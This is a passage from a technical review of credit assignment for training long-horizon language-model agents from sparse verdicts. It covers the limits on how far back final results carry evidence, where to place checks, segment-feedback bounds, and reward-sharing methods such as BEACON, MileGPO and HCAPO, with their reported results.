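More runs can separate the effects of individual steps only if the runs combine those steps differently. If the agent makes the bad edit in half of otherwise similar runs, comparing the average results of the two halves shows how much the edit worsened them. But if the edit always follows step 1, verdicts at the two ends can't separate the effects of the two steps, however many runs are judged.

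### How quickly the evidence fades

An agent may repair a mistake or spoil good work between a step and a later verdict. Runs that differed at that step become more alike, so the verdict contains less evidence about the step. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) derives a limit on how far back a verdict can provide evidence about earlier steps.

The derivation compares two cases that differ only in whether one particular step was good or bad. Let *P*(*z*) be the chance that the run is in state *z* just after the good step, and *Q*(*z*) the chance just after the bad one. The initial difference between the two cases is

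$$D=\sum_z\frac{\left(P(z)-Q(z)\right)^2}{Q(z)}$$

If a good step leaves the agent on track 66% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, *D* is about 0.1.

Suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction *h* of the difference. After *d* steps, at most $h^dD$ remains, and telling the two cases apart takes on the order of

$$\frac{1}{h^d D}$$

runs. With *n* runs, verdicts can therefore reach back at most about ln(*nD*)/ln(1/*h*) steps. For *D* = 0.1 and a million runs, that is about 110 steps if *h* is 0.9 and about 32 if *h* is 0.7. With only 10,000 runs, the limits are 66 and 19. Doubling the number of runs adds 6.6 steps in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

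These values of *h* are easier to interpret for a simple agent that is either on track or off track at each step and switches between the two with probability *q*. For this agent, *h* = (1 − 2*q*)², so an *h* of 0.9 means it switches on 2.6% of steps, and an *h* of 0.7 means 8.2%.

A run's outcome is weaker evidence about steps further from the end, even if the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose every mistake is permanent and the agent makes one on 5% of steps. If the step 100 steps before the end was bad, every run fails, but even if it was good, only 0.6% of runs succeed, because the agent almost always makes a later mistake. A developer would need about 170 runs in which that step was good to expect one success.

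To estimate *h* for a real agent, a developer could have every step judged in a small set of runs and count how often each kind of state follows another. In an example from Emadi, a run can be on track, contain a minor error or contain a fatal one. From "on track", the probabilities of these three states at the next step are 70%, 20% and 10%. From "fatal error", they are 10%, 20% and 70%. The two rows overlap by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, less than any other pair, and *h* is at most one minus this smallest overlap, or 0.6. (Emadi uses a cruder bound for this example, which gives 0.7.)

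Emadi tested the limit on artificial chains with ten states and a known *h*. At *h* = 0.7, with 1,000 runs for each case, a simple classifier told the cases apart with 89% accuracy one step before the verdict. Its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at about 23 steps, slightly short of the calculated limit of 26. These tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't measure how quickly evidence fades in language-model agents' runs, so the figures of 110 and 32 steps are only illustrations.

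Repeating the same task many times may add less evidence than the number of runs suggests. On grade-school maths problems, Emadi found that results of attempts at the same problem had a correlation of about 0.49, so 16 attempts provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. Much of that correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems, so it matters less when a developer restarts the agent from one saved state to compare two possible next steps, because the difficulty is then the same for both.

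### Where to put the checks

A check partway through a run gives earlier steps a closer verdict, so *d* counts only the steps to the next check. If evidence fades at the same rate throughout, the step at the start of the longest segment is the hardest to assess, so the best schedule makes that segment as short as possible. In a run of *n* steps with *m* checks before the final verdict, even spacing does this, and the longest segment is *n*/(*m* + 1) steps, rounded up. This rule is based only on the evidence, whereas the interval law for correcting runs balanced the resources spent on checks against wasted work.

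Three intermediate checks divide a 200-step run with *h* = 0.7 and *D* = 0.1 into segments of 50 steps. Assessing the first step of a segment would then take about 560 million runs. Seven checks shorten the segments to 25 steps and reduce the number of runs to about 75,000. If the developer has a million runs available, they need at least six checks.

Emadi compared schedules with three intermediate checks in a 20-step chain. The error for the worst-placed step was 0.41 with checks after steps 5, 10 and 15. It was 0.77 with checks after steps 2, 4 and 6, and also with checks after steps 14, 16 and 18, because both schedules leave a gap of 14 steps. For a random schedule whose longest gap was 11 steps, it was 0.69.

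When evidence fades faster at some steps than at others, the developer should measure distance by the amount of fading instead of the number of steps. A step that preserves a fraction $h_t$ of the evidence counts as ln(1/$h_t$), and a segment can total at most roughly ln(*nD*). A greedy rule gives the fewest checks. It starts at the beginning of the run, makes each segment as long as the limit allows, and places a check at the end of each one.

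In one of Emadi's examples, a company wants to know which of 50 contacts with a customer affected the final result. Each of the first 11 contacts preserves 60% of the difference, and each of the others preserves 95%. With 1,000 customers, *D* = 0.3 and a total error of 10%, the limit is 5.91. The first 11 contacts use 5.62 of it and the next five use another 0.26, so the greedy rule places a check after the 16th contact. The remaining 34 use 1.74, so they need no other check. A single check halfway through would leave the first segment over the limit.

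Judges' mistakes matter less here than one might expect. A judge that misses 30% of off-track states and flags 5% of sound ones preserves up to 48% of the remaining difference. That loss shortens the reach by about seven steps at *h* = 0.9 and two at *h* = 0.7, and the developer can compensate by roughly doubling the number of runs. Mistakes that favour one kind of step are more serious, because extra runs don't remove the bias.

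These schedules are necessary but may not be sufficient. Emadi describes steps within the limit as ones the developer can assess, but the general proof shows only that the developer can't assess steps beyond it. A method that reaches this limit exists for some specially constructed cases. In others, the developer may need more runs or closer checks.

### What the limit leaves out

A step beyond the limit has little effect on the verdict. If about half of the runs pass in a sample of a million, such a step changes the chance of passing by less than 0.05 percentage points, so a developer who cares only about the final result loses little by missing it. The exception is an agent that rarely succeeds. In the example with permanent mistakes, a single bad step ruins the run, but it hardly affects the verdicts because nearly all runs fail for other reasons. That step will matter a lot once the agent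 makes fewer mistakes.

The bound also applies only to tests that use verdicts alone, whereas a learner normally has the whole record of each run. Suppose the agent that switches between on track and off track on 2.6% of steps passes a run if it ends on track. Being on track 110 steps before the end then raises its chance of passing by only 0.3 percentage points. Detecting this by comparing final verdicts takes over 400,000 runs.

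A learner that can see whether the agent is on track has a much easier task. It can count how often the agent goes on or off track at each step, then combine those rates to estimate the effect on the final result. Each rate concerns two neighbouring steps, so the signal doesn't weaken with distance. With 1,000 runs, the learner can estimate the 0.3-point effect with a standard error of about 0.03.

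It is hard to tell which states are on track. If a judge has to label them, the developer is back to checking every step. Judging fewer steps saves work only if the learner can detect from the records that different runs have reached the same kind of state.

### When final results are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that in such cases final results can be nearly as useful as rewards for every step. In its setting, each step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees the steps of old runs but only each run's total reward. It looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every combination of state and action, so that the rewards in each run add up as closely as possible to that run's total. It can then use the rule to train a new agent as if it had seen rewards for every step.

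For a new agent, the error in the predicted total is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *N* the number of old runs, *M* the number of candidate rules and *δ* the chance that the bound fails. The coverage *C* is the largest ratio between how often the new agent takes an action in a given state and how often the old runs contain it. If *C* stays the same, doubling the length of a run requires eight times as many runs. Under Emadi's bound with *h* = 0.7, moving the verdict from 25 to 50 steps away requires about 7,500 times as many.

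Totals are enough, even though many different splits produce the same total. Suppose the rule scores every first half of a run 0.1 too high and every second half 0.1 too low. The totals are right, and they stay right for a new agent because its runs also have both halves. The error would matter if the rule overrated only some first halves. But if different first halves lead to the same state and various second halves follow from there, such a rule can't match the totals of all the combinations.

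The rule can therefore predict the new agent's results correctly and still be wrong about individual steps. Correct predictions are enough for choosing a better agent but not for finding faults. In the five-step example, if the old runs always contain the bad edit after step 1, the rule can divide the +0.1 between the two steps in any way. It is then unreliable for an agent that skips the edit, and the old runs don't cover that agent's behaviour anyway.

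The coverage assumption separates this result from Emadi's. Suppose the old agent chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, the new agent always takes the first, and earlier choices don't affect the state. Every action the new agent takes appears in half of the old runs, so *C* is 2. If the state instead includes the whole history, only one old run in about a million matches the new agent's, and *C* is about a million. Jia and colleagues note that this happens when a language model's state is all the text so far, because the last state then contains the entire run.

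Emadi argues that long runs fall outside their result because coverage worsens exponentially with length. It does if every record counts as its own state, but not with the simplified states in Emadi's theory. In the example with three kinds of state, each has at least a 10% chance of coming next, whatever the current state, so a new agent can't be in any of them more than ten times as often as the old one was, however long the run. If the old agent also tried every relevant action reasonably often, coverage is good.

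Poor coverage doesn't prove that step verdicts would help either. Jia and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, even a learner that sees every step's reward needs a number of runs proportional to *C*. The learner needs to recognize when two records describe the same situation. It can plausibly do this for a coding agent if the files and test results capture everything relevant, but this is less plausible for open research, where each run may explore something new. Starting several attempts from the same saved state deliberately creates some overlap between runs.

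### Pass or fail on each segment

Most developers collect verdicts more often than once per run but less often than once per step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide a run of *H* steps into *m* equal segments and give the learner one verdict on each. Every step has a hidden reward between −*r* and *r*. They measure regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns while learning than it would by always acting in the best way.

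They first consider pass-or-fail verdicts. If the rewards in a segment add up to *x*, the segment passes with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Regret then scales with

$$\exp\left(\frac{Hr}{2m}\right)$$

and Du and colleagues prove that no method can avoid an exponential factor of essentially this size. For a run of 24 steps with *r* = 1, the factor changes as follows.

| Segments | Steps in each | exp(*Hr*/2*m*) | Chance that a segment fails if all its steps are good | Same, with one bad step |
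|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 163,000 | less than one in a billion | less than one in a billion |
| 6 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 12 | 2 | 2.7 | 11.9% | 50% |

The last two columns, which count a good step as +1 and a bad one as −1, show where the exponential comes from. When the whole run gets one verdict, a run with a bad step is almost as likely to pass as a perfect one, so the learner receives only passes. Shorter segments have totals closer to zero, where a single step noticeably changes the chance of passing.

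Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. The lower bounds also contain a factor of √*m*, which offsets some of the gain from very short segments. With this factor included, going from one segment to six reduces the product from 163,000 to 18. Twelve segments reduce it to 9.4, and judging all 24 steps separately reduces it only to 8.1.

The exponential depends on the range of possible totals, not on the number of steps itself. It also describes the worst case, when nearly every segment passes or nearly every segment fails. The model fixes the pass mark at zero, but a developer can often move it. With a pass mark of 23, a perfect 24-step run would pass 73% of the time, and a run with one bad step would pass 27% of the time. One verdict per run would then be informative, at least while most runs score close to the mark. When almost every run is acceptable, a developer may therefore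 learn more by asking whether a run is better than the agent's usual work than by asking whether it is acceptable.

Comparisons between runs can saturate too. If one run is far better, the judge nearly always prefers it, so the verdict doesn't show how much better it is. When the learner sees only which of two runs a judge prefers, Jia and colleagues' error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible total.

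### Numerical totals

Du and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret hardly depends on *m* when the judge instead reports the total reward of each segment, with some noise. Extra segments give the learner more totals, but each total covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel.

In this model, every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in a single total for 24 steps has a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9. If the run is instead scored as six totals of four steps each, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 2, but the noise in their sum still has a standard deviation of 4.9. The learner only has to know which way of acting gives the highest total for the whole run, so the six totals are about as useful as the single one.

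In simulations with 100 steps and *r* = 0.5, Du and colleagues varied the number of segments from 1 to 100. With pass-or-fail verdicts, regret fell steeply as the number of segments rose. With totals, regret stayed nearly flat, dropping slightly when there were many segments. The tasks were artificial and very small, with nine states in the pass-or-fail test and three in the totals test.

A real judge's errors may not follow this pattern. If a language model's score is off by about as much for a long segment as for a short one, fewer scores give a more accurate total, although they provide less information about its parts. If the judge loses track of details in long segments, shorter ones are better. A developer can score the same runs in long and short segments, then compare the totals with a trusted measure to see which works better.

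Totals also work only if the learner can see the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Zhuo and colleagues that if the learner sees only each run's total, worst-case regret must grow exponentially with the length of the run. Records of the steps therefore matter as much as the scores, as in the comparison between Emadi's result and that of Jia and colleagues.

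### Segments of unequal length

Du and colleagues assume that every state can recur exactly and that all segments have the same length. Liu, Wang and colleagues relax both assumptions. They describe states and actions by a limited number of known features, so that the learner can generalise to situations it hasn't seen, and find the same contrast between pass-or-fail verdicts and totals. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they also let the learner divide each finished run into segments of any length. If the lengths are $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, their bound on regret contains the factor

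$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(e^{\ell_i r}+2+e^{-\ell_i r}\right)}$$

For 24 steps, six segments and *r* = 1, it has these values.

| Lengths of the six segments | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 18 |
| 6, 6, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 31 |
| 14, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1,097 |

The longest segment dominates the sum, much as the longest gap determined the worst case in Emadi's schedules. For a given number of segments, the factor is smallest when all segments are the same length. This result concerns one bound, and Liu, Wang and colleagues leave open whether a better method could benefit from unequal segments.

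In the simulations with four and six segments, regret was lowest when the segments were equal in length and generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. But *r* was only 0.1. At that value, the factor for the most uneven division in the table is just 3% higher than for the equal one, so the simulations hardly test the exponential penalty.

The bound is another reason to set a maximum segment length when checks happen at subgoal boundaries. It doesn't show that equal segments are better than subgoals overall, because the model assumes a judge can assess any stretch of steps equally well. A verdict on a finished subgoal may be reliable enough to make up for some unevenness in segment length.

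### Which verdict to ask for

If the aim is to improve the final result and the learner can recognise similar states, the judge should give each segment a numerical score. The developer can then use few segments without losing much. But the scores have to reflect real differences between segments. If a judge gives nearly every segment seven or eight out of ten, its scores saturate as pass-or-fail verdicts do.

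Counting completed subgoals is one way to get a usable number. Adding up step-by-step progress scores would probably give a worse total, because the best judge in OSWorld-Pro was much less reliable at judging progress than at judging completion.

If the judge estimates the chance of success instead, the developer should reward the agent for the change in that estimate since the last check, not for the estimate itself. In the five-step example, the chance of success after the bad edit is 0.5, so a reward equal to the estimate would reward a harmful step. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding an action for how much it improves on the expected value leads to the best policy, while rewarding it for its own value can lead to a worse one. The judge should also make each estimate without knowing how the run ended, unlike JEV when it read whole runs.

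When a check gives only a pass or fail, the segments should be short and similar in length, and the check should be one that the agent's work sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the result is almost always the same, the developer can raise the standard or shorten the segments.

A verdict on a later result can't reveal an earlier fault that didn't change it, such as issuing a correct refund without checking eligibility. The reply contains no evidence of the fault, so the judge has to assess the step itself, however many runs there are.

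## Turning sparse verdicts into a training signal

When a developer trains an agent, every step needs some reward, including the steps that no judge assessed. The rule for rewarding those steps can greatly affect how well the agent performs. In one experiment with the BEACON method, success rates ranged from 72% to 91% with the same agent and subgoals, depending on how the method rewarded the steps before each subgoal.

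### The baseline: one result for every step

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight, and a test scores each run. GRPO then calculates each run's advantage, which is how much better it did than the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the result of run *i* (1 for success, 0 for failure), and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's results. If two of eight runs succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every step gets the advantage of its run. Training then follows the policy gradient

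$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters *θ* to make the action more likely. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Useful actions in failed runs are therefore penalised too. Over many runs this evens out, because useful actions appear more often in successes, but the signal is noisy. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the noise while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. They looked at actions that the agent took from the same state in several runs. At the peak, GRPO rewarded over 40% of these actions in some runs and penalised them in others. Less than 20%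 of the signal remained after these rewards and penalties cancelled out.

GRPO also provides no training signal when every run in a group fails, because all the results are equal. In the same experiment, 39–47% of runs completed at least one subgoal before failing, and GRPO gave them no credit for that progress.

### Sharing a segment's reward among its steps

Suppose a segment starts after step $t_{k-1}$ and ends at step $t_k$, where a check finds that the agent has completed a subgoal worth a reward *R*. The simplest rule gives each step an equal share:

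$$r_t = \frac{R}{t_k - t_{k-1}}$$

This rewards mistakes too, like the bad edit in the five-step example. Another rule gives more to steps closer to the subgoal:

$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t}$$

With *γ* = 0.95 and a ten-step segment, the last step gets *R* and the first gets 0.63*R*. The rule assumes that later steps did more to complete the subgoal, which is often wrong. For example, finding the right file early may matter more than saving the finished script.

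BEACON, a method from Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses this second rule. A program detects when the agent completes a subgoal. In ALFWorld, it looks for messages showing that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it looks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, reports completed subgoals itself. Steps after the last completed subgoal get no subgoal reward.

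BEACON then calculates advantages at two scales. The run's advantage is the same as in GRPO. The segment advantage compares a step's reward with the average reward per step in the same segment, counting only runs that reached the same subgoal:

$$A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t} = r_{i,t} - \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{j\in G_k}\frac{R_k^{(j)}}{\ell_k^{(j)}}$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of runs that reached subgoal *k*, $R_k^{(j)}$ is the total reward of all steps in that segment of run *j*, and $\ell_k^{(j)}$ is the number of steps. The advantage used for training is

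$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t}$$

with *λ* = 1 in the experiments.

For example, suppose two runs reach the first subgoal, one in four steps and the other in ten, and *R* = 1. The average rewards per step are 0.93 and 0.80, so the comparison value is 0.865. The segment advantage averages +0.06 in the fast run and −0.06 in the slow one. BEACON therefore rewards reaching a subgoal quickly, but it doesn't identify which steps helped. The slow run's first step gets the lowest advantage (−0.235) even if it was the best step in the segment.

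A later failure doesn't change these segment advantages, so good early work keeps some credit. This is reasonable if success after a subgoal depends on the state the agent has reached, not on how it got there. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is only approximate when, for example, a task has a time limit and a slow start leaves less time for the rest.

### BEACON's results

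The table shows the share of test tasks completed. GiGPO is a method that compares actions taken from the same state.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 72.8% | 21.1% | 56.8% |
| | GiGPO | 86.1% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| | BEACON | 91.4% | 45.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 77.6% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
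| | GiGPO | 90.8% | 53.4% | 72.8% |
| | BEACON | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |

The gain over GRPO was largest on long ALFWorld tasks, where the smaller model's success rate rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. But the figures for long tasks are identical to those for a single task type, in which the agent must find two objects. With 128 test tasks and six task types, the long category probably contains only about 20 tasks. All the experiments also used a single random seed, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

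Wang, Yan and colleagues then changed one part of BEACON at a time, using the smaller model.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the subgoals ignored | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Five random positions treated as subgoals | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the step that completes a subgoal | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Same reward for every step in a completed segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
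| No segment advantage (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| No run advantage | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Ignoring half of the subgoals removed about half of the gain over GRPO on ALFWorld and less than half on WebShop. A judge that misses half of the completed subgoals might have a similar effect. Treating random positions as subgoals hardly helped, so dividing the run is not enough without some evidence of progress at the boundaries. The random-position result doesn't test fixed-interval checks, because a judge at a fixed interval can still mark a segment as failed.

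Equal rewards did poorly because this version sets *γ* to 1, so every step in a completed segment gets the full *R*. The average reward per step is then also *R*, which makes the segment advantage zero in every completed segment and leaves the method little more than GRPO. Dividing a fixed *R* by the number of steps would have kept the difference between fast and slow runs (0.25 and 0.10 per step in the example), but Wang, Yan and colleagues didn't test that rule.

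Without the run advantage, the ALFWorld agent completed only 23.4% of tasks. Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute this to actions that complete subgoals but lead to task failure. The final result should therefore stay in the reward even when the subgoal verdicts are reliable.

### Comparing different actions from the same state

Position in a segment is a weak clue to what a step contributed. A better one is what happened when the agent did something else in the same situation. GiGPO looks for states that appear in several runs and compares the actions taken from them. It first calculates the discounted return of each action:

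$$G_{i,t} = \sum_{u=t}^{T_i}\gamma^{\,u-t}\,r_{i,u}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of steps in run *i*. If the only reward is 1 for final success, the return is *γ* raised to the number of steps remaining, or 0 if the run fails. GiGPO compares this return with the average return for all actions taken from the same state and adds the result to the run's advantage.

Suppose three runs open the same drawer. In two, the agent takes a mug and succeeds, after five more steps in one and ten in the other. In the third, it walks away and fails. With *γ* = 0.95, the returns are 0.77, 0.60 and 0, and subtracting their average gives the actions scores of 0.32, 0.14 and −0.46. This comparison uses only the final result of each run, but it requires states that recur or several attempts from the same saved state.

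In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer subgoals from recurring states, so nobody has to write a detector as for BEACON. They found that about 74% of steps early in training on ALFWorld and WebShop began in a state that several runs shared. MileGPO merges the eight runs on a task into a graph, with states as points and steps as arrows. The method builds on GraphGPO, which rewards a step according to the shortest known path from the new state to success. But GraphGPO often fails to separate alternative actions, giving the same credit to 54.4% of pairs of actions from the same state in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop.

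MileGPO treats intermediate states that successful runs visited as possible subgoals, and scores each state *v* by

$$S(v) = w_s\max\left(p(v)-\bar p,\,0\right)+w_m\,m(v)+w_c\,C(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the success rate of the runs that visited the state, $\bar p$ is the success rate of the whole group, *m*(*v*) is the share of successful runs that visited it, and *C*(*v*) measures how well connected it is in the graph. The weights *w* set the importance of each term. It also looks for traps, which are states that only failed runs visited and that either appear in several failures or recur within a run. A step earns extra reward for moving towards a high-scoring subgoal and loses reward for moving towards a trap.

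Eight runs are few for this purpose. If four succeed, a state that has no effect on the outcome and appears in two runs has a 21% chance of appearing only in successful ones. MileGPO therefore examines the steps leading into each possible subgoal. It checks whether they brought the agent closer to success, and whether they succeeded more often than other steps from the same starting state. It raises the scores of subgoals with this support and lowers those of subgoals without it, unless many successful runs visited them.

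These precautions seem to be necessary. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with ALFWorld tasks that differed from those in training.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no inferred subgoals | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Inferred subgoals, all weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Subgoals weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Using inferred subgoals with equal weights did slightly worse than using none. On WebShop, weighting the subgoals by score gained 3.4 points, more than the largest spread in the results (2.4 points). The 1.0-point loss from equal weights and the final gain of 1.4 points are both smaller than that spread. The spreads mostly come from repeating the test rather than the training, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

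BEACON's results are not directly comparable because Qian and colleagues trained for 300 rounds instead of 150 and allowed longer runs. They trained for more rounds because the earlier methods were still improving at their published settings. Neither method uses a costly judge to find its boundaries. MileGPO uses final results that training needs anyway, and BEACON uses a program that reads the environment's output. Without such a program, a developer could use a judge's verdicts on segments in BEACON's formulas, but the judge's mistakes would then affect the rewards.

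### Hindsight estimates by the model itself

An agent's own model can also be used to estimate which steps mattered once the result is known. Hindsight credit assignment compares the probability of an action given the outcome with its probability beforehand. If the agent had a 20% chance of taking an action, but a 60% chance in runs that succeed, the ratio is 3 and the action gets more credit.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply this idea in a method called HCAPO. They add the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measure how probable each recorded action then seems. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this takes only 8.3% of the training time. For step *t* of a run with *T* steps and final result *R*, the credit is

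$$Q_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}R\;\cdot\;\text{clip}\left(\frac{h_t}{\bar h},\,0.8,\,1.2\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the action's score in hindsight, $\bar h$ is the average score in the run, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. HCAPO compares this credit with the group's average and adds the result to the run's advantage.

The average $\bar h$ stands in for the action's probability before the outcome was known, which is hard to calculate. As a result, HCAPO may give more credit to an obvious action, such as opening the door in front of the agent, than to an unusual but good one. Because the formula multiplies by *R*, every step in a failed run gets zero credit, so the useful script in the calendar run would get none.

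With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, about the same as GiGPO and well above GRPO. Increasing the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 1 raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 72.8% to 87.0%. But that term also contains the discount $\gamma^{T-t}$. Over ten steps, the discount reduces credit by 40%, while the hindsight ratio can reduce it by at most 20%. Tan and colleagues didn't test the discount alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from hindsight.

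Other methods also score steps without a separate judge. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores each action by the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained agent and its probability under the reference model used in training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains a reward model alongside the agent and combines the reward model's step scores with the run's advantage.

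A developer can test such scores before relying on them. *QVal* measures whether a method ranks actions in the same order as a strong agent's chances of success after taking each one. Across 21 methods and four environments, simple prompts consistently did better than recent, more specialised methods. Asking a cheap model a plain question is therefore worth trying before adopting a complicated rule for unjudged steps.

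### When the judge sees only random steps

If the judge checks steps at random, inverse-probability weighting works for training as it does for estimating error rates. Let *y*ₜ be the score the judge would give step *t*, *p* the chance of checking each step, and *ξ*ₜ equal to 1 if the judge checks it and 0 otherwise. Dividing each observed score by *p* gives the gradient

$$\hat g=\sum_t \frac{\xi_t}{p}\,y_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

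The expected gradient is then the same as if the judge had scored every step. If the system decides on each step independently, the draws add a variance of

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_t y_t^2\,\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right\rVert^2$$

The factor in front is 1 when the judge checks half of the steps, 9 when it checks 10%, and 99 when it checks 1%.

If the steps' contributions to the gradient are roughly uncorrelated, checking only 10% of steps makes the step rewards about ten times as noisy, so the developer needs about ten times as many runs to average out the noise. That takes about as many checks as judging every step of the original runs, and about ten times as much work by the agent.

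Sampling is more useful when step rewards are only part of the signal. If they account for 20% of the gradient's variance and the final result accounts for the rest, checking 10% of steps multiplies the total variance by 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The developer then needs 2.8 times as many runs but only 28% as many checks. This is worthwhile if checks are expensive compared with runs.

Centring the scores reduces the noise further. If sound steps usually score 0.9, then at a 10% checking rate a judged sound step counts as 9 and an unjudged one as 0, though the steps are essentially alike. Subtracting 0.9 from every score first makes both count as 0 and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Using a lightweight scorer to predict each step's score reduces the noise even more if the predictions are good. Training then uses the prediction plus the judge's correction divided by *p*, as in Zrnic and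 Candès's method for measurement. GRPO's division by the standard deviation needs care because sampling noise raises the standard deviation and so shrinks the rewards.

Some developers may prefer to give unjudged steps a reward of zero and leave the judged scores unchanged. If every step has the same chance *p* of being judged, the expected gradient from the step rewards is *p* times what it would be if every step were judged. Its direction stays the same, but the step rewards count for less relative to the final result.

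If the chance depends on the step, the objective itself changes. The agent learns as if the reward for action *a* in state *s* were

$$p(s,a)\,y(s,a)$$

If a trigger sends the judge 90% of edits to test files but only 2% of other steps, a mistake in a test file counts, on average, 45 times as much as an equally bad mistake elsewhere. Dividing each score by its step's probability of being judged corrects this, as long as that probability is never zero.

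### Does finer reward improve training?

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, varied how much detail from a judge enters the reward. Their judge, a model with 9 billion parameters, reads a complete run by a computer-use agent, scores the run, and assigns each step to one of nine classes with fixed scores. By default, the reward for a run of *N* steps is

$$R = S^{\text{run}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}S_t^{\text{step}}$$

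GRPO then gives every step the same advantage, so the step scores affect only the run's total. The researchers tested simpler versions on tasks in Impress, a presentation program. The success rates come from the benchmark's own rules.

| Reward for training | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail from the benchmark's rules | 30.4% |
| Pass or fail from the judge | 35.9% |
| Judge's numerical score for the run | 33.6% |
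| Numerical score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores to the numerical score raised success by 5.2 points. Wan and colleagues estimated from three pairs of repeated training runs that the standard deviation is about 2 points for a single run and 2.8 points for the difference between two runs. The gain is therefore less than two standard deviations of a difference, and the lead over a plain pass or fail is only about one.

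They also tried adding each step's own score to that step's reward, but this did not consistently help. Across two agents and three groups of tasks, success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points compared with the default, averaging −1.6. Changes of 10 points are much larger than the estimated noise. That estimate is based on three pairs and may be too low, or the effect may differ between settings.

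The judge's step verdicts may not have been accurate enough. On a separate set of difficult runs, it caught only 33.1% of faulty steps, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Averaging over a run can cancel some of these mistakes, but step-level rewards apply each one to a particular action. In JEV on ALFWorld, by contrast, step scores clearly helped when they assessed whether the action had been useful.

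### What training on final results leaves out

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after training them only on final results. They used two tasks where software can measure the quality of each step. In FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, it can calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a complete program at each turn, and the measure is the share of tests the program passes.

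The researchers had both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model choose an action 16 times from each of the same states. The trained version's choices were better on average in only 42.8% of states in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. In states that followed a mistake, its choices were better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases, respectively. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward per run rose by 0.331 while the average step quality fell by 0.097. The agent had become better at recovering from mistakes without becoming better at avoiding them.

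This is a problem when the agent has few turns or cannot undo its actions. On DeepCoder-MT with the full ten turns, training raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts from 48.3% to 59.0%, but with a quarter of the turns, it lowered that share from 34.0% to 29.2%.

On FrozenLake, better step rewards, whether from exact move values or GiGPO, made the agent less dependent on having many turns. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO succeeded on 38.4% of tasks and GRPO on 28.7%. On BFCL, a test of tool use with no exact measure of step quality, the figures were 3.4% and 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every proposed action from 0 to 10. They found that even this strong judge could not provide consistently good step rewards, particularly on BFCL, so checking every step does not guarantee a useful training signal.

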